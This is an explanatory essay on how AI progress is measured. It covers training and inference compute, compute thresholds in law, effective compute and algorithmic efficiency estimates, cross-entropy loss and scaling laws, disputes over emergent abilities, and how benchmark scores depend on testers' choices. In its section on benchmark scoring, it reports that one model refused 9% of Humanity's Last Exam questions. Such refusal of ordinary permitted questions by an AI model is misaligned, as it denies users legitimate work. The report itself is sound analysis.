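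Training compute does not include inference-time compute, which a system uses when it answers. A reasoning system can work longer on a hard problem without any change in its training compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch's single trend line for training compute shows no matching acceleration. Better post-training and longer answers both contributed to the faster rise, but the two rates do not show how much each contributed.

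Some developers now report how long a model took as well as its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If more time improves scores on these tasks, the gap would presumably be wider with equal time.

Adding inference operations to the total would not fully solve the problem, because inference speed also depends on memory and the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity in operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

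### Undisclosed figures

Two engineers with the developer's records could probably agree on a model's training compute, but outsiders rarely have those records. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. These figures imply between 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days, a more than fourfold range that does not include uncertainty about the chips' utilisation rate.

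Where even that much information is missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from performance. It fits curves of benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the score of the model in question. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but using such estimates to show that compute drives performance would be circular, so Epoch advises researchers to exclude them from such analyses. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch asks developers and researchers to publish the figures routinely, which would also make it easier to separate the effects of scale from those of better algorithms.

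### Compute thresholds in law

Forecasters and regulators can use training compute without treating it as a measure of capability. Forecasters can predict the supply of chips, electricity and money more easily than they can predict discoveries. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take but can't yet test what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers can therefore use compute to decide which developers must report to a regulator or carry out extra tests.

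The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places additional duties on its developer. The threshold only has to catch most of the models that deserve a closer look, even if it doesn't rank models correctly. Findings by Mertens and colleagues on the best-scoring models suggest that such a threshold could do this, at least up to early 2025.

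A compute threshold does not correspond to a fixed level of capability. As methods improve, developers can build models below the threshold that match older ones above it, and extra post-training or inference can extend what those models can do. The number of models above any given threshold also grows quickly. Grok 3 became the first known model above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would have to keep raising the threshold to examine only the most capable models, but might have to lower it to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability.

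## Effective compute

Effective compute combines the growth of training compute with the gains from better network designs, training procedures and data in one number:

effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

The efficiency multiplier is the compute that an older training method would need to reach some result, divided by the compute that a newer method needs to reach the same result. If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and the older method would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP to match it, the multiplier is 3 and the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A "method" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more data.

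### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used as their baseline AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in the ImageNet collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained later classifiers, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

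The result depended on details of the comparison. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. With a higher accuracy target on the same photographs, the factor was 10 over four years, and for translation from English to French it was 61 over three years.

Hernandez and Brown then calculated effective compute for the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2018, physical compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency on the AlexNet task 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They described this calculation as more speculative than the rest of their work, since it applied a gain in image classification to systems that played games or processed language.

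For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on published results. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on predicting standard collections of text, and fitted the equation

L = A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

where L is loss (a model's average prediction error), N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens, and t is time in years. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token go further. Because compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the multiplier grows at the rate a + b.

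Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so the implied growth in effective compute is about 22 billion-fold. But they did not observe an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data.

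The equation also treats all developers at a given date as equally good. Anson Ho, the first author, later called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho accepted an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### How far recent estimates disagree

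Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from capability scores that they had computed from many benchmarks. They assumed that

score = k · ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the return to compute and b reflects the quality of the method. To find k, they used three families of LLaMA models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe but differed in compute. They then measured how fast b rose among the best models. Their central estimate was a sixfold fall in required compute each year. The answer depended heavily on k, however: the LLaMA 2 family implied a fourfold fall and the LLaMA 3.1 family a 20-fold one.

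Some recent estimates are much lower or higher. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each capability level, and finds that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools three estimates for training and one for the compute needed to run a model, and gets about 2.5 times a year.

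| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores from many benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
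| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5 times (1.5 to 7.5) |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing, so averaging them would not give a better answer. Their disagreement also matters for compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites yearly gains from threefold to 60-fold. To keep catching the same dangerous capabilities, regulators would have to lower a threshold after three years by a factor of 27 at the low end and 216,000 at the high end.

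Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. But Ho finds such a rate hard to reconcile with the models themselves. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs do not look different enough to explain that.

### Why the multiplier changes with scale

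This may be partly because many efficiency gains grow with compute. The formula for effective compute works best if a new method reduces the compute requirement by the same factor at every scale. If that factor grows with scale, there is no single multiplier.

A small difference between two methods is enough to cause this. Loss has a floor that no model can get below, and the part above the floor is called reducible loss. Suppose that reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 under an old method and C^−0.06 under a new one, with the same constant in front. To match a new model trained with C FLOP, the old method needs an amount C_old such that

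C_old^−0.05 = C^−0.06, so C_old = C^1.2

The multiplier is C^1.2 / C = C^0.2. At 10^20 FLOP it is 10^4, and at 10^25 FLOP it is 10^5. Between those two scales, physical compute grows by a factor of 10^5 and effective compute by 10^6, although nobody has improved the method. A developer who kept the new method and used five times as much compute each year would appear to make algorithmic progress of 38% a year, because 5^0.2 is about 1.38.

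Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing small transformers, with up to 29 million parameters, with LSTMs, which many language models used before the transformer. Reducible loss fell with compute C as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the larger compute budgets typical of 2017, the fitted curves implied a factor of about 77.

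Most of the smaller changes tested, such as a different way to encode the position of each word, gave gains of less than two times each and seemed to help about equally at all scales. The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to a total gain of 21.7 times, but a transformer with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

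Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and added estimates from other research. This gave a total multiplier of 3,360 over LSTMs. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of it, measured in logarithms. The advantage of both changes depends on scale.

These experiments are good evidence that the multiplier depends on scale, but weak evidence for its size at 10^22 FLOP, which is several orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

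Recent models show the effect less clearly. Mertens and colleagues found that the return to compute on MMLU-Pro was higher in the later two of their three periods, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their data start in October 2022, when transformers were already standard, so the analysis could not have detected the effect of the switch from LSTMs.

### The baseline as a base year

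OpenAI introduced the AlexNet result by saying that compute in 2012 is not equal to compute in 2019, much as dollars from different years are not equal until adjusted for inflation. The comparison is apt because adjusting for inflation has a similar problem.

Suppose a household buys ten loaves of bread at £1 each and one phone at £10. Some years later, bread costs £2 a loaf and phones cost £5 each, and the household buys five loaves and four phones. The first basket has gone from £20 to £25, so prices have risen by 25%. The second basket would have cost £45 at the old prices and now costs £30, so prices have fallen by a third. Both calculations are correct, but they give different weights to bread and phones.

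Measured growth in effective compute also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The multiplier grew by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stayed at two when measured against ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the second figure, citing work in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also increases with compute, with estimates of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20. If that is right, growth against ordinary transformers would not be zero, but it would still differ from growth against LSTMs.

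Statisticians often handle changing baskets by updating the base regularly and linking the yearly changes. Researchers could do the same with training methods, but the linked total would not match a direct comparison. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, a developer who switches methods at 10^20 FLOP gains a factor of 10^4, for an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP. Scaling to 10^25 FLOP with the new method multiplies this by 10^5, giving 10^29 FLOP. Yet the original method would need 10^30 FLOP to match the final model.

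### When no multiplier exists

Sometimes the old method cannot match the new method's result with any amount of compute. A program that predicts each word from the two words before it will improve with more data, but it cannot use a name from the previous page. Its loss levels off, and if a newer model gets below that level, the multiplier has no finite value.

Hernandez and Brown describe a related problem with measuring new capabilities. Their measurements began with AlexNet and left out the progress that made it possible. They write that comparing a modern system with brute-force search would "yield an astronomical number that might not have much meaning", and they recommend showing the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases. The most important advances may therefore be the hardest to include in effective compute.

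Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, and Ho writes that none of the estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* fully captures the gains from post-training. Part of the improvement in reasoning models also comes from the extra compute they use each time they answer. A multiplier for training compute would include that improvement but not the extra compute.

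Reinforcement learning may also have no multiplier at small scales. If a model almost never finds a correct answer, training has few successes to reinforce. Forethought thinks the gains probably depend on scale, but finds no study that gives the multiplier as a clear function of compute.

Better data makes it harder to separate methods from compute. Ho thinks improvements in data may account for most of the measured gains. Distillation can make the gains look especially large. The small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That is a multiplier of more than 30, but only if the compute used to train BERT is excluded.

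### Why forecasters still use it

Effective compute combines scale and method in one unit with a true zero. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the effect of better algorithms as equivalent to having more hardware, which is a useful way to think about what a developer can achieve with a fixed number of chips.

AI companies reason in similar terms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic has called improvements in algorithms and architecture "compute multipliers". Cotra uses effective compute to interpret METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. If better methods and more compute had contributed equally to progress before, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra suggests that methods sped up by a factor of roughly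 2.5 to 3.

This calculation assumes that the two contributions are separate. If the multiplier itself rises with compute, some of the progress credited to researchers comes from larger training runs and would slow if those runs stopped growing. The same uncertainty affects forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

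Effective compute is well defined when researchers fix the measure of performance, name a baseline method that can reach the same result, and count the same kinds of computation for both methods. If one model has twice the effective compute of another, the baseline would need twice as many operations to match it. If one method's advantage over another is the same at every scale, switching the baseline between them multiplies every value by the same number, so the ratios between models stay the same. If the advantage varies with scale, switching the baseline preserves the ranking of models but changes the ratios, so a doubling on one baseline may be more or less than a doubling on another.

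## Loss and prediction error

Researchers estimating the effective compute of language models often use loss, the average prediction error, as the measure of performance they hold fixed. Loss resembles a physical measurement more than test scores do, because a computer can calculate it to several decimal places from a model and a piece of text, without anyone writing questions or marking answers.

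### How to calculate loss

During pre-training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The cross-entropy loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens.

Suppose a model reads "the cat sat", with one token per word, and gives "the" a probability of 1/2, "cat" 1/4 and "sat" 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits per token. Researchers usually use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, and the average here would be about 1.39 nats per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

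Perplexity converts the loss into a number of options by raising 2 to the loss in bits, or e to the loss in nats. Here the result is 2² = 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss per token also depends on how a model splits up the text. A second model might split "the cat sat" into six pieces and give the whole text the same probability as before, 1/64. It predicts the text equally well, yet its loss is 1 bit per token instead of 2, and its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Bits per byte removes this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. "The cat sat" is 11 bytes, one for each letter or space, so both models score 6/11, or about 0.55 bits per byte. The comparison is fair as long as both models are tested on the same text.

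### The scaling law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law with model size, data and compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and fitted the equation

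L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss that comes from a model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their constants differed from the originals, mainly because the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, as that team confirmed.

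| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Two models from Google DeepMind show how the equation works. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about the same compute. With the re-estimated constants, the predicted losses in nats per token are

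Gopher: 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.00

Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

Gopher's larger size helps it a little, but its shortage of data hurts it more. Chinchilla also did better on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Similar laws hold outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to small models of particle-physics data and used it to predict the loss of five larger models, each to within 1% of the actual value. The larger models were trained with up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit.

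Loss shares many of the properties that made transistor count useful. It is precisely defined, has a true zero and changes continuously, and developers can plan for a particular value before they start an expensive training run.

### The floor

The true zero of the loss scale is of little practical use because the lowest achievable loss, E, is well above it. Under the re-estimated constants, E makes up about 92% of Chinchilla's loss. The remaining 8% is reducible loss, which would be a more natural measure of progress.

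But reducible loss depends on an estimate of E. With the original constants, Chinchilla's total loss is 1.92 and its reducible loss is 0.23. With the other set, they are 1.97 and 0.16. The total losses differ by less than 3%, but the original constants leave nearly 50% more room for improvement.

E also depends on the text. Legal forms full of standard phrases are easier to predict than poems. When *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the equation to C4, a collection of filtered web pages, E came to about 1.87. This is close to the 1.82 (standard error 0.03) that Besiroglu and colleagues found for a different collection, but both collections contain a great deal of web text. Keeping the definition of loss fixed for decades would require using the same text, and later models might have seen that text in training. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to Chinchilla's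 results on text prediction because it had trained on about four times as much data as Gopher and so might have seen more of the test text.

Uncertainty about the floor matters most when people convert loss into compute. The curve is so flat near the floor that, by the re-estimated constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about twice the compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted curves to four published sets of training runs and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in each set. For the same loss, curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that range comes from imperfect fitting, which better software can reduce, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

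The equation itself may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which roughly halved the prediction error within the range of one large dataset.

### From loss to task scores

Loss predicts task scores well when models learn from the same text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks and found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that this held even when researchers randomised the models' architecture, as long as the composition of the training text stayed the same.

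Equal drops in loss did not bring equal gains in benchmark scores. Scores on trivia questions rose steadily as loss fell. MMLU scores stayed at about 25%, the result of random guessing with four options, until loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then began to rise. A drop in loss from 2.6 to 2.4 would have left MMLU scores near 25%, while a drop from 2.2 to 2.0 would have clearly raised them.

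Thresholds like this one are central to a dispute about sudden abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these sudden jumps in ability mostly come from how researchers score the answers.

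By definition, a model whose loss on a token is L nats gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L). If a correct answer requires K such tokens and the chances of getting each one right are independent, the probability of a correct answer is e^(−KL). The table shows how this probability changes as loss falls in equal steps.

| Loss per token of the answer | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right |
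|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

The model improves steadily, but a tester who accepts only complete five-token answers would see almost nothing happen and then a rapid rise.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used arithmetic problems to test whether sudden improvements in OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models depended on the scoring rule. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

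Jason Wei answered in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that strict scoring is often the right kind. If a person asks for 15 + 23, they want 38, and an answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful. A smooth measure would help if researchers could use it to predict when the strict score will rise, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's losses from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. On one task, writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the loss itself suddenly changed direction.

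Later experiments support both sides. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU by the probability that models gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues followed small models through training, with ten random starting points for each size. On a task that required copying a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of a model and the next. The jump came at different times for different starting points, usually earlier in larger models, and some of the smallest models never learned the task.

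Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jumps to changes in attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The changes coincided with the jumps, and when the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, at least for simple tasks and models of up to 410 million parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

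Average loss combines a very large number of separate predictions, so it can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear in jumps. A forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly might still not know which new abilities would come with it.

### Where prediction fails

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores followed a simple, predictable relationship with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or got worse as loss fell.

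The choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher on the test, but the C4 models scored higher when loss was measured on computer code instead.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 5% to 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability.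 On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the right answer's probability with those of the other options, the share fell to 40%.

Better methods can recover some of the lost information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks. Standard curves were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, while a neural network that used the losses on individual tokens and a model's earlier scores was off by 1.99. This improvement is useful to a developer with access to a model's training history, but it requires giving up the single average that made loss attractive as a measure of progress.

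### Models trained beyond text prediction

Most of these studies tested models straight from pre-training. The models people use have usually also gone through post-training, which can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text. They compared this ranking with the models' scores on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Loss on web text therefore did not reliably predict how these models ranked on the tests.

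Even on worked solutions to the test problems, a weighted loss had a correlation of only 0.33 with test scores. Patel and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.81 by combining 80 statistics about how each model predicted the solutions, such as how often the next token was among its top five guesses. They chose the weights using scores on other tests. A model's predictions thus contain a good deal of information about its ability, but average loss discards much of it.

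Changing the instructions given to a model can also improve its results without changing the model or its loss on a fixed text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step.

Leading developers seldom publish loss figures for their most advanced models, and outsiders can't calculate them without the model's weights or the probabilities behind its output. Du and colleagues noted that even Meta, which let people download its Llama models, published charts of loss and task performance for the first generation but not the second. Published figures would still be hard to compare if each company used its own text and its own way of splitting it into tokens.

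### The comparison with reaction time

Reaction time, a measure used in psychology, has strengths and weaknesses similar to those of loss. It forms a ratio scale, so someone who responds in 200 milliseconds is twice as fast as someone who takes 400. People with faster reactions also tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests, but being twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as intelligent.

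Loss is a precise measure of prediction, which is only one correlate of ability. Halving a model's reducible loss would be a definite improvement in prediction, but it would not show how much more capable the model had become.

Defenders of loss can reply that prediction is much closer to intelligence than reaction time is. A model has to follow the clues to predict the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story, and follow the mathematics to predict the next line of a proof. If a model could do this for everything people write, it is hard to say what general ability it would lack. The evidence for loss is also stronger than the evidence for reaction time. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. For individual programming tests, the correlation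 was between −0.9 and −1.

This reply makes a good case that loss reflects general ability in models that have only learned to predict text. The results of Patel and colleagues show that loss reflects ability much less well in reasoning models. Average loss also gives every token equal weight, so a model that got slightly better at predicting common phrases could lower its loss as much as one that learned to name the murderer in a detective novel. And a linear relationship between loss and benchmark scores would show that equal drops in loss are equal gains in ability only if equal increases in score are too, which is doubtful for scores that cannot go above 100%.

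## Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are closer than average loss to what users want to know, because they measure whether a model completes tasks rather than how well it predicts text. Developers also publish them with almost every new model. But a score depends on many choices by the tester, and a percentage score cannot rise above 100, however much models improve.

### How testers arrive at a score

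FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting its answer as a short program. It can use up to a million tokens per problem, but once it reaches 660,000 it has to submit an answer in its next message. The score is the percentage of problems the model answers correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

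A benchmark's designers also have to choose its problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that 12.3% took their tasks only from readily available data. Such tasks may not be representative. For example, examiners writing a no-calculator mathematics exam pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

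Testers must also decide how to treat a model that refuses to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the questions it refused, but fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

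Tools can add several points. A summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. The software around the model can matter more. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation also recorded the higher score, using a different setup called a provider adapter.

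A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting every problem solved in at least one run raises the total to eight (17%).

None of these choices is wrong in itself. A company that plans to give a model web access will want to know how well it performs with that access. But two engineers can test the same model on the same benchmark and honestly report very different scores, which would be hard to do if they were counting the transistors on a chip.

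### What a percentage point is worth

The ratio of two models' benchmark scores doesn't measure the ratio of their abilities, because it also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80. If the tester adds 100 easy questions and both models get all of them right, their scores become 70% and 90%. The better model's score was twice the other's and is now about 1.3 times as high, although neither model has changed.

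Equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability. A rise from 50% to 51% cuts errors by 2%, from 50 in every hundred answers to 49, while a rise from 98% to 99% halves them, from two to one.

Which comparison matters depends on the use. If a company uses a model to read 10,000 invoices, either gain prevents 100 mistakes, and the two gains are worth the same if every mistake costs the same to fix. But if the company will stop checking invoices by hand only when the model misreads at most one in a hundred, the rise from 98% to 99% is worth far more.

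Researchers often convert scores into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, as Mertens and colleagues did. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 51% is a gain of 0.04, and a rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70, almost 18 times as much. The table shows an invented series of yearly results in all three forms.

| Year | Accuracy | Error rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
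| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | −2.0 |
| 2 | 37.8% | 62.2% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 4.0 |

The model's accuracy rose by 26, 35, 19 and 6 points in successive years, so progress measured in points sped up and then slowed sharply. But the share of its remaining errors that the model eliminated each year kept rising, from 29% to 57%, 72% and 76%, so progress by that measure never slowed. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.5 every year, a steady rate.

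Log-odds have no ceiling, so they are attractive for a long series. But equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability only if scores rise with ability along a logistic curve, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether they do. Log-odds also magnify luck near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, one lucky guess can turn 98% into 99%. In log-odds, that gain is about as large as going from 50% to 67%, which takes 17 more correct answers.

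### Ceilings and saturation

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced the HLE benchmark because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. When HLE was released in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8.0%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

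FrontierMath scores rose even further. No model solved more than 2% of the problems when the benchmark appeared in November 2024, according to the company Digital Applied (2026). By September 2026 the best score was 94%, as Benjamin Todd noted in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

The low starting point on HLE was partly deliberate. Phan and colleagues tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these. Filtering with different models would have produced a different set of questions and a different starting score. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence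 of progress.

The highest possible score is also uncertain, because some reference answers are wrong. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a lower error rate in a smaller sample, with wrong or physically impossible reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions. *HLE-Verified* used a stricter standard, which also excluded ambiguous questions.

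Benchmark makers can badly underestimate how many of their problems contain errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* mentioned known errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

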